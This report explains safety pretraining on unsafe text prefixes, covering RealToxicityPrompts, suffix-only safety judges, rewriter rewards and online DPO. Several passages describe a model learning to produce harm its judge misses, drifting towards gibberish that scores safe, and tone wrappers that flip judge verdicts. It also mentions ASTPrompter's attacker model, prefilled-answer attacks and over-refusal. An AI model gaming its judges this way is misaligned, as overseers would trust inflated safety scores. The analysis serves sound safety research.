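# Pretraining for safety on unsafe prefixes: whether a model's continuations of harmful text become safer

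## Language models that continue harmful text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by running a large body of writing through it, mostly pages collected from the web, and adjusting its parameters so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. For a document w₁, …, w_T the model's probability is a product of such predictions:

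p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, lowers the sum of −log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_t₋₁) over the whole corpus. To generate text, the program draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it and predicts again.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because web pages contain both patterns. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Developers train it on example exchanges and then, commonly, on human preferences. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) describes this second step, in which annotators compare two outputs and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers then deploy the model to users,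 usually in a conversation format and sometimes with extra filters.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict likely continuations, whether or not they are good. The loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the frequencies of the corpus, which includes abusive text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used an automated scorer to estimate that 4.3% of the documents in the training corpus of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were toxic. Even a small share like this is enough to make a model continue abuse, because the opening of a text is strong evidence of what kind of text it is. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of documents are abusive, and that half of those open with an insult, compared with one in a thousand of the others. A document that opens with an insult then has about a 95% chance of being abusive, so an accurate predictor continues the abuse. *GLaM*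 (2021), a paper on a large model of that name, reported that more toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations.

### Prefix, suffix and the probability at stake

Cut a document in two. The part before the cut is the prefix, x, and the part after it is the suffix, y. Any text that someone or something offers to follow x is a continuation. The probability of the whole factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

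Safety training on prefixes tries to change the second factor by moving probability from harmful continuations of an unsafe x to safe ones. It does not necessarily change p(x), the probability that the model writes the unsafe prefix itself. That probability matters a good deal when the model writes without a prompt, but hardly matters when a user supplies x, for example by pasting in a hateful post.

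In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) divide pretraining text into chunks of 128 tokens. They treat the latest chunk x_j as the suffix and the earlier chunks x₁, …, x_j₋₁ as the prefix, and train the model to produce a good suffix given the prefix. When the text is unsafe, they change the suffix and leave the prefix alone. They argue that if they cleaned the whole document, the model would no longer be exposed to unsafe inputs at all.

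Gehman and colleagues found that further training on clean text reduced GPT-2's toxicity proportionally more when it had no prompt than when it was continuing toxic text. They used about 150,000 documents with very low toxicity scores. The chance of at least one toxic output in 25 fell from 0.33 to 0.09 with no prompt, a drop of nearly three quarters, and from 0.88 to 0.59 after toxic prompts, a drop of a third.

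Training on p(y | x) can also shift p(x) as a side effect, because the same parameters produce both. In addition, Tan and colleagues split each sample into prefix and suffix at a random point, so a chunk that belongs to the prefix under one cut would belong to the suffix under an earlier one. Safe targets for these middle chunks should make some unsafe prefixes less likely too, though the very opening of a document is never a target.

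### What makes a prefix unsafe

Text does not come labeled as safe or unsafe, so identifying unsafe prefixes requires a rule for classifying text. Let r be such a rule, and let U_r = {x : r(x) = unsafe} be the set of unsafe prefixes. A different rule may change both this set and any result measured on it.

Tan and colleagues selected prefixes differently for training and evaluation. For training, they filtered whole documents from RedPajama, a large public web corpus. The code they print keeps a document only if it contains at least five words from a list of curse words and its web domain has a blocklist category. They note that cutting such a document at a random point can leave a harmless prefix, so they added a second stage for validation and testing. A judge (a language model prompted to rate text) assessed each prefix eight times, and they kept only the prefixes it rated "unsafe" every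 time. The judge was asked whether the text was safe but was given no definition of safety. The test prefixes are therefore more strictly selected than the training prefixes, and they favour text that this particular judge consistently rates unsafe.

Human labellers can have inconsistent ideas of what is harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues audited a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, whose crowdworkers had to provoke harmful replies without guidelines on what counted as harm. Some wrote about violent crime, while one asked what the model would spell with alphabet soup.

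Consider how four passages fare under such rules.

Most judges would flag a forum post that insults another member with a slur. But the document filter would drop the post if it contained only one listed word, or if the forum's domain were not on a blocklist. And if the post is cut before the slur, the prefix is harmless.

A history book that quotes a dictator's speech against a minority contains the same words as the speech itself. A judge can take the historian's framing into account if the prefix includes the introduction, but can't tell scholarship from propaganda if only the quotation is left. The label may also be misleading about what should follow, since an accurate history might continue the quotation.

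A villain's threat in a novel can be labeled "unsafe" because of its wording, even though a menacing next line may be what the writer needs. Tan and colleagues concede this for film scripts with bad characters. Membership in U_r depends only on the prefix and the rule used to label it, so it does not settle whether a dark continuation is a failure.

A medical passage on sexual anatomy or fatal doses can end up in U_r even though most readers would call it safe. A word list that includes such terms would flag it, although the requirement that text also come from a blocklisted domain would probably spare a hospital's website. Statistical classifiers have a related weakness. Gehman and colleagues cite evidence that toxicity detectors rely on individual words and overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority identity or is written in African American English.

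Unsafe prefixes are easy to confuse with other inputs that feature in safety tests:

- A direct request asks an assistant for harmful help. Its wording can be polite and free of any harmful content, and a refusal is a sensible reply. A half-finished forum post asks for nothing, so "I can't help with that" would be an odd way to continue it.
- An adversarially optimised prompt comes from a search for whatever tokens make a model misbehave. Wallace and colleagues found such triggers for GPT-2 in 2019, and they read as nonsense. Unsafe prefixes from a corpus are things people wrote for other people, and good behaviour on them is weak evidence about inputs that an attacker has searched for.
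- In a prefilled answer, someone supplies the first words of the assistant's own reply, for instance an agreement to help, and the model carries on from there. This is the nearest relative of an unsafe prefix, because in both cases the model continues text that already leans towards harm. But a prefilled answer follows a request and speaks in the assistant's voice.
- Harmless text with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, belongs in U_r under no sensible rule. Models trained for safety sometimes refuse it anyway, a failure that Chehbouni and colleagues discuss under the name of exaggerated safety.

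### RealToxicityPrompts

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues released the first large dataset for testing how language models continue harmful text. The nearest earlier study, by Sheng and colleagues, had used 60 templates. Gehman and colleagues started from OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training corpus made up of pages Reddit users had linked to. They split it into sentences and scored each one with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. They read its score, a number between 0 and 1, as the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion.

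Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so the team oversampled them by taking 25,000 sentences from each of four equal ranges of toxicity score. They split every sentence in half by word count and scored each half separately. The first halves are the prompts, which this report calls prefixes. At a threshold of 0.5, about 22,000 prefixes are toxic and 77,000 are not. The prefixes average 11.7 tokens.

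By design, half of the full sentences scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. Fewer than half of those can have a toxic first half, so much of the dataset's toxicity appears only after the cut. Gehman and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between the scores of the two halves (r = −0.08), which seems at odds with the idea that abuse predicts more abuse. They concluded that toxicity usually stays within one half of a sentence. The sampling probably also contributes to this correlation. One toxic half can be enough to put a sentence in the toxic bands, so a clean first half is followed by a toxic second half more often in this sample than on the web at large. Because models learn from text closer to the web at large, the human second halves are a poor guide to how toxic a typical continuation would be.

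The experiment covered five models without safety training. GPT-1 was trained on books, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 mainly on web text. CTRL takes a control token that sets the domain of its output, and the team ran it once in web mode and once in Wikipedia mode. For each prefix, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and computed two metrics from the continuations' Perspective scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prefixes. Toxicity probability is the share of prefixes for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

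| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prefixes | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prefixes | Toxicity probability, toxic prefixes | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

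As expected, toxic prefixes led to toxic text more often than non-toxic ones. More troubling, about half of the non-toxic prefixes led to toxic text at least once. Larger scale didn't visibly help, since GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did about as badly as the tested version of GPT-2, which had 124 million. Wikipedia mode didn't help much either when the model was given a prefix.

Both metrics describe the worst of 25 attempts. A toxicity probability of 0.88 means that 88% of toxic prefixes led to at least one toxic continuation in 25, not that 88% of continuations were toxic. If every toxic prefix carried the same risk and the draws were independent, 0.88 would correspond to about 8% of single continuations, and GPT-2's 0.48 on non-toxic prefixes to under 3%. Prefixes differ in risk, so the true averages are higher, but they can still be far below the reported figures. The worst case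 is arguably the right thing to measure for a product that answers millions of times a day.

The scorer, Perspective, is another source of error. When three of the researchers labelled samples by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of web documents but only 80% of GPT-2's outputs, the kind of text the benchmark scores.

For some years the two metrics were the standard measures of detoxification. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct* used them to compare seven ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. Researchers still use the dataset in 2026, but often in altered form. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) both use only its roughly 1,200 "challenging" prompts, which Gehman and colleagues had flagged because they drew highly toxic text from every unmodified model. The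 second paper adds English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a newer collection of 425,000 prompts in 17 languages. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study on GPT-2, sampled one continuation per prompt, which gives an average risk but no worst case.

Jigsaw has changed the Perspective classifier over the years, so old and new scores are not comparable, and *Test-Time Detoxification* had to rescore all its baselines. *TriEval* (2026) uses a language model as the judge to avoid depending on Perspective. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun the original benchmark with its original scorer. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a lesson about the whole field's measurement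 infrastructure.

Tan and colleagues also use the prompts with a language model as judge, but with a single greedy continuation per prompt, built from the most likely token at each step. In this setup, their base model, a Llama 2 variant with 1.4 billion parameters, has a safe rate of 88.1%, which rises to 96.0% after their safety pretraining. These figures are not comparable with the table above. A model can do well on one greedy continuation per prompt and still produce something toxic when sampled 25 times.

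## What a safe continuation is and how judges score it

Suppose that a forum post complains about an immigrant family who have moved into the writer's street. It calls them vermin, then breaks off halfway through a sentence about what the neighbours ought to do. Most judges would label this prefix unsafe. Here are five continuations:

- The harmful one finishes the sentence with a plan to frighten the family into leaving.
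- The neutral one turns to parking permits and the state of the pavement.
- In the critical one, another member replies that the post is cruel, quotes "vermin" back at its author and explains where such talk has led before.
- The refusal reads "I can't help with that request."
- The meaningless one repeats a few words and punctuation marks.

Whether the critical reply counts as safe depends on what "safe" means. A continuation can be harmless by itself, if someone who read only the continuation would find nothing wrong with it. It can be harmless in place, if adding it makes the passage no more harmful. Or it can be corrective, if it makes the whole passage less harmful than the prefix alone. The parking paragraph is harmless by itself and in place. The critical reply is corrective, but a strict reader who saw only the reply could object that it repeats the insult.

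| Continuation | Harmless by itself | Harmless in place | Good continuation of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | No | No, though it is fluent and on topic |
| Neutral | Yes | Yes | Passable, but it lets the insult stand |
| Critical | Debatable | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal | Yes | Yes | No, since nobody asked for anything |
| Meaningless | Yes | Yes | No |

A scorer that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" can at best separate the harmful continuation from the other four. It can't rank the critical reply above the gibberish, so training on its scores alone doesn't teach a model to prefer the critical reply.

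In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made several kinds of safe text from harmful web pages. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite some pages as podcasts, classroom lectures and similar formats that explain why the material is sensitive. They wanted every sentence to be safe on its own. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which someone asks for harmful help and an assistant declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They then used those dialogues to produce articles of moral education.

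All of these are new documents. Continuing an unsafe prefix is harder because the model has to start in the middle of a hateful sentence and steer the text toward something better.

### From a continuation to a safety score

Tan and colleagues use two safety judges. During training, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scores the candidates. For testing they switch to GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI. Both judges get the same prompt, and the procedure is short:

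1. A program inserts the candidate continuation, up to 128 tokens long, into the prompt. It leaves the prefix out.
2. The prompt asks whether the text is safe and requests brief reasoning before the answer.
3. The judge writes its reasoning and ends with a final yes or no.
4. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0.

Judges write out an analysis before deciding because, according to several studies that Tan and colleagues cite, this makes them more robust.

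As in the selection of test prefixes, the prompt doesn't define safety, and it doesn't say how to treat quotation or fiction, so the judge applies whatever standard its developers trained into it. Maini and colleagues were more explicit when they built a filter for training data. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grade web text from 0 to 5 under a written rubric and give a short reason for each grade. A graded score can distinguish a mild insult from an incitement to murder, which a yes-or-no answer can't do. However, a prompt that leaves safety undefined can catch harms nobody thought to list.

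Tan and colleagues report evidence on how much the wording of a judge's prompt matters for factuality, but not for safety. They asked several judges to look for false statements in 200 suffixes from ordinary web text, using four versions of a prompt. GPT-4o found a "definite hallucination" in 39.5% of the texts under the strictest wording and in 1.5% under a more relaxed one. Results also varied by judge: under the same wording, the share was 2% for GPT-4o, 21% for GPT-OSS-120B and zero for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For safety they print only one prompt and no such comparison, so it's unclear how much their safe rates would change if they asked a different question.

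### What goes wrong without the prefix

The safety score J_safe(y) depends only on the continuation y, so y gets the same score after a hateful post as after a recipe. Ignoring the prefix can cause an unsafe continuation to be scored as safe, or a safe one as unsafe.

Missed harm occurs when y is harmless by itself but harmful in context. Suppose the forum post continues, "They're both at work until six on weekdays, and the back gate doesn't lock." By itself, this could come from a note to a plumber, but after the post it reads as an invitation to break in. No judge, however capable, could distinguish these two cases from y alone.

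Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, ran into this problem from the attacker's side. They trained one model to write plausible text that leads another model into unsafe continuations, so they needed a measure of success. One of their illustrations contains a sentence that blames an identity group for most terrorist attacks, and then a remark that it's understandable for Americans to fear "them". The remark has no target unless the accusation comes with it. Hardy and colleagues therefore reward the attacker for

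α · R(y) + ζ · R(a, y),

plus a term for how likely the attacking text is. Here a is the attacking text, R is an unsafety score between 0 and 1, and α and ζ are weights. R(y) covers the continuation by itself, while R(a, y) covers the two texts together and can pick up harm that neither contains separately.

A judge can raise a false alarm when y repeats harmful words for a good purpose. The critical reply quotes "vermin", and a judge that reacts to the word will mark it down. False alarms are more likely when the condemnation lies outside y. If a history book is cut just before a dictator's speech, the suffix may contain nothing but the speech, since 128 tokens is only about a hundred English words.

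The judge's false alarms could teach a model to change the subject instead of answering abuse. Suppose the judge votes five times and flags the critical reply twice. That reply earns 0.6 for safety, while the paragraph about parking earns 1, so a model trained on this score alone would learn to favor the parking paragraph. We can't tell from Tan and colleagues' safe rates whether this happens, because a judge that works as intended counts both continuations as safe.

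Leaving out the prefix can still help, because a judge given the whole passage and the same question might answer "unsafe" for every candidate. The prefix alone makes the passage unsafe, and the model would learn nothing from identical scores. It would probably be better to give the judge the prefix as context and ask only about the continuation.

### The quality score and the votes

When they score quality, Tan and colleagues do give the judge the prefix, along with two continuations, and ask it to choose the more coherent one. If both are coherent, it should choose the one that is more factual and otherwise better. They tell it to ignore whether a continuation feels unfinished, which makes sense because every candidate stops at 128 tokens. The prompt doesn't mention safety or allow a tie.

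The judge compares every candidate with every other. With K candidates, the quality score of candidate i is

q_i = (number of comparisons that i wins) / (K − 1).

In the main safety experiment, the candidates are sixteen rollouts and the original suffix, which makes 136 pairs. The result lies between 0 and 1, like the safety score, but it is relative to the other candidates, so one continuation ranks highest even if all seventeen are bad.

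Quality scoring should penalize gibberish and abrupt changes of subject, and probably refusals too, since they read badly as the second half of a forum post. But it doesn't help when the safety judge misses harm. The sentence about the back gate follows naturally from the post, so it can win on quality and also get full marks for safety.

During training, the judge answers each question five times per rollout, with random sampling so that the answers can differ. Averaging the five yes-or-no votes gives a safety score in steps of 0.2. In testing, GPT-OSS-120B judges each continuation under eight random seeds and the majority decides, so five yes votes out of eight count the same as eight.

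Repeated votes reduce random error. If each vote has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. But repeated votes don't correct errors caused by missing information. A judge that isn't shown the forum post will label the back-gate sentence safe on almost every vote.

### How Tan and colleagues trained the 8B judge

The 8B model's judgments of both safety and quality were initially close to chance in validation, so Tan and colleagues trained it on examples with known answers.

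For safety, a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels. It judged suffixes from RedPajama with the same safety prompt, eight times each, and the team kept only the suffixes on which all eight verdicts agreed. They used 3,192 of these for training and 512 for validation. The 8B model was then trained by reinforcement learning. It wrote its own reasoning and verdict, and received a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the 70B model's label and 0 if it didn't, so nobody had to write examples of good reasoning. The average reward for safety levelled off at about 0.94 after roughly 100 of the 500 training steps.

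The 0.94 measures the judge's agreement with another Llama model, not with people. For example, if people would endorse 90% of the 70B model's labels, a judge that matches 94% of those labels could agree with people on anywhere from 84% to 96% of the examples. The figure would be 96% if the judge differed from the 70B model only where that model was wrong, and 84% if it differed only where that model was right.

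The 0.94 figure also comes from cases that were easy for the 70B model. A text that the model labels unsafe half the time has less than a 1% chance of passing the eight-out-of-eight filter, and even one it labels unsafe nine times out of ten passes only 43% of the time. Rollouts aren't filtered this way, so the judge will probably have to score many borderline texts in training, and the 0.94 is weak evidence of how well it scores them.

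Unanimity doesn't correct bias either. If the 70B model always mislabels frank medical passages as obscene, its eight labels for each passage will agree, and the 8B judge will learn the same error.

Human labels would be an imperfect standard, since Chehbouni and colleagues found inconsistencies among crowdworkers. But a sample labelled by several people under a written definition would show the size and direction of the gap. Gehman and colleagues did a small check like this for Perspective, while Tan and colleagues report none for their safety judge.

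They trained the same model to judge quality at the same time, using 75,432 examples. The 70B model spoiled real suffixes, and the judge had to tell each original from its spoiled version. This was hard even for the 70B model, which picked correctly 66% of the time on text from Stack Exchange and 85% on Wikipedia. Without further training, the models the team tried tended to favour continuations that felt complete over ones that fitted the context. The team prompted the 70B model for "some factual inaccuracies or unsafe content" when spoiling a suffix, so the trained judge may also mark unsafe text down on quality, which would make the two scores less separate in training than the prompts suggest. GPT-OSS-120B, which judges quality in testing, did not have this training.

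### Perspective, Llama Guard and the HarmBench judge

Other scorers differ from this one mainly in what they receive and what question they answer.

| Scorer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | One text | Toxicity score from 0 to 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Preceding text and a reply | Probability that the reply is unsafe under a fixed list of hazards |
| HarmBench judge | A harmful behaviour and a reply | Yes or no: does the reply carry out the behaviour? |
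| Tan and colleagues' safety judge | The continuation | Yes or no, with no listed harms |

Perspective would probably give the back-gate sentence a low toxicity score and the critical reply a higher one because of the quoted insult. A language model that receives only the suffix has the same weaknesses. Perspective also has a narrower target because it looks for rudeness, so it could miss a politely worded plan for a burglary.

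Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, can take context into account. Hardy and colleagues used its estimate of the probability that a reply is unsafe, given the attacking text and anything before it. A classifier of this type could in principle detect the purpose of the back-gate sentence. Llama Guard is designed for conversations, though, so Hardy and colleagues put the attacking text in the user's turn and the continuation in the assistant's. A forum post has neither a user nor an assistant, and this mismatch may make the scores less accurate. The researchers also warn that the classifier ignores many factors that affect whether a text is safe.

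HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests. Its judge, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters fine-tuned for the task, checks whether a reply carries out a particular harmful behaviour. This question is much more precise than whether a text is safe, but somebody has to specify the behaviour, and unsafe prefixes from the web don't include that specification. The judge also doesn't distinguish between a refusal, a change of subject and gibberish, since none of them carries out the behaviour.

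Maini and colleagues partly bridge the gap between requests and prefixes. To test base models, they rewrote known harmful requests as openings for the model to complete, so each opening has a specific harm behind it. In a separate test of whether models refuse harmless requests too often, they had GPT-4o-mini sort replies into four classes: compliant and helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partly refusing and fully refusing. A similar scheme for continuations could separate most of the five rows in the table above.

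### How often judges err

*Know Thy Judge* (2025) tests four safety classifiers: the HarmBench judge, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. It reports two error rates separately, because a single accuracy figure would hide them. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of unsafe texts that the judge labels safe, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe texts that it labels unsafe. The study measures both rates on ordinary examples, examples in different styles and outputs altered to fool the judge.

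These rates determine what a reported safe rate means. If s is the true share of safe continuations, then

measured safe rate = s · (1 − FPR) + (1 − s) · FNR.

Suppose the FPR is 5% and the FNR is 10%. A model whose continuations are safe 70% of the time then gets a measured safe rate of 69.5%. As long as both rates stay fixed, judge error can't create a gain, and each percentage point of real improvement raises the measured rate by only 0.85 points. But training against a judge can change the rates. If the model learns to produce harm that the judge misses, and the FNR rises to 40%, the measured safe rate rises to 78.5% even though the true rate is still 70%.

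Using a different judge for testing, as Tan and colleagues do, reduces this risk, because GPT-OSS-120B may not share the quirks of a small Llama model. It can't remove errors that both judges make, and neither judge is given the prefix.

Some of Tan and colleagues' later results indicate how far the two judges agree. They drew eight continuations per prompt from the base model, had the 8B judge pick the safest, and had GPT-OSS-120B assess the choice. On harmful requests from the XSTest benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B called the chosen continuation safe 81% of the time, compared with 44% for an average continuation. When GPT-OSS-120B made the choice itself, that rose to 92%. Choosing with the 8B judge therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement that choosing with GPT-OSS-120B did.

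On ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech towards minority groups, the order is reversed, with 89.0% when the 8B judge chooses and 86.8% when GPT-OSS-120B does. If GPT-OSS-120B always gave the same text the same verdict, another judge's choices could not score higher than its own under those verdicts. The reversal most likely comes from noise in its verdicts, though the team may also have computed the two figures slightly differently.

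In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of tone and presentation on judges' verdicts. They took 600 replies to harmful requests, half of them harmful and half refusals, and added fixed text before or after each one. The reply itself stayed the same, so any change of verdict was an error by the judge. They tested nine of these additions on eight judges, and also measured how often each judge contradicted itself on identical input.

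Most judges' verdicts barely changed. Among the vulnerable judges, wrappers that changed only the tone flipped up to 2.1% of verdicts, several times those judges' own rate of inconsistency. For GPT-4o-mini, rewording the grading prompt to tell the judge to ignore tone made the attack about ten times weaker. Tan and colleagues' safety prompt has no such instruction.

A shift of 2.1% is small beside the eight-point rise in safe rate that Tan and colleagues report on RealToxicityPrompts. But Zhou and colleagues tried nine fixed wrappers, while reinforcement learning moves a model towards whatever its judge rewards, for thousands of steps. They also tested the judges on replies to requests, and continuations of web text might be easier or harder to judge. Small differences between safe rates probably mean little. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the judges disagreed about which of the tested models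 was safest, and the ranking was unstable even without wrappers.

### Fiction, history and the control token

So far an unsafe continuation has counted as a failure, but novels and histories sometimes need one. For example, a thriller would be bad if every threat in it turned into an apology.

Rewriting can remove facts as well as atmosphere. One page Maini and colleagues reframed was a listing for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original gives the place and year and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs, which is arguably the most damning detail on the page. In the rewrite, a parent explains the picture to a child in gentle terms. The excerpt they print calls lynching a painful part of the country's history but omits all three details.

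Tan and colleagues reply that, for film scripts and similar cases, developers could train a model to write both safe and unsafe text, using a control token, a special symbol that switches safety on or off when the model is in use. They think this might be better than removing the model's ability to write unsafe text. In support, they cite *Too Good to Be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which is about how language models fail to play villains.

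The reply is a reasonable answer to the concern about lost ability, but Tan and colleagues propose the switch without testing it. The switch would also depend on the same kind of judge. If a suffix-only judge decided which token each text gets, it would label the back-gate sentence safe and the historian's quotation unsafe. A school that kept the switch on "safe" would then lose the quotation but still get the back-gate sentence.

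A single switch is also coarse, because "unsafe" covers both a convincing poisoner, which a crime writer needs, and a working recipe for poison, which the writer doesn't. A company that runs the model on its own servers can reserve the unsafe mode for particular customers, but once it publishes the model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can turn safety off.

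## How safer continuations are made a goal of pretraining

A judge's scores don't change a model until something turns them into an update of its parameters. Tan and colleagues do this with a method they call Self-Improving Pretraining. Ordinary pretraining pushes a model towards whatever came next in the document. Self-Improving Pretraining pushes it towards whichever of several continuations scores best, and the document's own continuation is only one of the candidates. A training step runs like this:

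1. The program takes a document from the corpus and cuts it into a prefix and an original suffix of 128 tokens. An unsafe prefix stays as it is.
2. The program collects candidate continuations. The pool can include the original suffix, a rewritten suffix and up to 16 rollouts, which the model in training generates from the prefix.
3. The judge scores each candidate for safety and for quality, and the program adds the two scores.
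4. An optimiser adjusts the model so that the best candidate becomes more likely after this prefix. One version of the method also makes the worst candidate less likely.
5. The updated model generates the rollouts for the next step.

The judge and the rewriter stay fixed throughout training. Tan and colleagues call the method self-improving because they expect developers to use their own previous generation of models for both roles. In the safety experiments, the judge and the rewriter are newer and larger than the model in training, with 8 billion parameters compared with 1.4 billion. The team ran only one round of self-improvement in these experiments.

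### The rewriter

The rewriter receives the prefix and the original suffix, with instructions to write a better continuation of the same length. It should replace unsafe content with text that is as safe as possible while still useful, and copy the suffix if it is already good. Because the cut between prefix and suffix can fall mid-sentence, the prompt repeats the last five words of the prefix just before the rewrite begins, which helps the new text follow smoothly.

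An ordinary Llama model tended to refuse this job when the text was unsafe, so the team trained one for it by reinforcement learning. They used 73,080 suffixes that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had unanimously labelled safe or unsafe. Write x for the prefix, y for the original suffix and ŷ for the rewrite. If y is safe, the reward is

R_safe = 1 if ŷ = y, and 0 otherwise.

If y is unsafe, the reward is

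R_unsafe = ½ · [J_qual(ŷ, y | x) + J_safe(ŷ)].

J_qual is the judge's score for whether ŷ continues x better than y does, and J_safe is its score for whether ŷ is safe. Both are averages over five runs of the judge.

The first reward keeps the rewriter from editing text that doesn't need it, and changing even one of the 128 tokens reduces the reward to zero. The second reward discourages two shortcuts. A rewriter that copied the unsafe suffix would score 0 for safety and about 0.5 for quality, because the judge would be comparing two identical texts, so its reward would be about 0.25. A rewriter that always produced the same harmless but irrelevant sentence would score 1 for safety and 0 for quality, for a reward of 0.5. To get a reward of 1, a rewrite must be safe and read better than the original.

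Before training, the 8B model averaged about 0.5 on unsafe suffixes, no better than the irrelevant sentence would score. It copied only about a tenth of the safe suffixes exactly. Its copying score was still rising after 500 steps. The team used the final checkpoint, whose output shared about 98% of its tokens with safe originals.

The overlap on unsafe suffixes averaged about 63% and hardly changed during training, which suggests that the rewriter mostly edits the harmful text instead of starting afresh. In the forum post about the immigrant family, for example, it might keep the writer's irritation with the neighbours but replace the plan to frighten them with a complaint to the landlord. That continuation would be harmless in context, but unlike the critical reply, it wouldn't correct the insult.

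The rewriter can also learn from wrong labels, because the 70B model assigned them without being given the prefix. If that model labelled the sentence about the unlocked back gate as safe, the rewriter would be rewarded for copying it, even though the rewriter's own prompt contains the hateful post.

### Rewriting the suffix or the whole document

Suppose that a developer cleans a whole document instead, turning the unsafe pair (x, y) into a safe pair (x′, y′). Next-token training on the result lowers

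−log p(x′) − log p(y′ | x′).

Training on a rewritten suffix lowers

−log p(ŷ | x).

The unsafe prefix x appears only in the second expression. A model trained on cleaned documents learns to continue safe text with safe text, and its behaviour after x depends on how well this generalises. Training on rewritten suffixes directly teaches the model to continue x safely.

Other safety pretraining methods prepare their data without using the model being trained. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reuses Maini and colleagues' datasets and varies when they are added during pretraining. The training targets in these datasets stay the same regardless of what the model has learned so far. Self-Improving Pretraining uses rollouts from the model, so it can respond to the mistakes the model is currently making.

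### Scoring four candidates

Here is an example with invented scores. The prefix is the forum post that calls the family vermin, and the pool holds the original suffix and three rollouts. As before, the judge votes five times on the safety of each and compares every pair for quality.

| Candidate | Safety votes | Safety score | Quality wins | Quality score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suffix: a plan to frighten the family | 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
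| Rollout A: another member objects and quotes "vermin" | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| Rollout B: clumsy further insults | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Rollout C: repeated words and punctuation marks | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Rollout A, the critical reply, has the highest sum and becomes the chosen text, while rollout B, the clumsy insults, has the lowest and becomes the rejected text. The update therefore pushes the model towards A and away from B. The plan to frighten the family is the most dangerous of the four texts, but the update doesn't push directly against it, because it gets as many points for fluency as the gibberish gets for harmlessness.

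If we drop the quality score, rollout C ranks first with 1.00 and the original suffix last with 0.00. The model now moves away from the plan but towards gibberish. Over thousands of steps, it could learn that meaningless text is the safest way to continue anything.

The ranking also depends on how the two scores are weighted. Let the total be the safety score plus λ times the quality score. Rollout A beats the gibberish if 0.80 + 0.67λ > 1, so λ must be above about 0.3. It beats the original suffix if 0.80 + 0.67λ > λ, so λ must be below about 2.4. Tan and colleagues weight the scores equally (λ = 1), which falls within this range, but other scores would give a different range.

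One candidate is always ranked best and another worst, even when the judge gives them all the same safety score. If every candidate is unsafe, the update makes the best-written harmful text more likely. If every candidate is safe, the update depends on quality alone, which should happen more often as the model improves. Tan and colleagues report that in later runs that used only rollouts as candidates, the judge called about 60 to 80% of even the rejected rollouts safe by step 100. From then on, many updates must have taught the model to write better safe text rather than to avoid unsafe text.

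### Online DPO

The main continued run turns each chosen and rejected pair into an update with online DPO. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 as a simpler way to train on preferences. "Online" means that the program builds fresh pairs during training from the model's current rollouts. Tan and colleagues name the method without printing its loss. In its standard form the loss for one pair is

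L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ log (π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] ).

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the prefix, y⁺ the chosen continuation and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to continuation y after prefix x, and θ stands for its parameters. This is the p(y | x) of earlier formulas, with the model named.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this training began.
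- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference.
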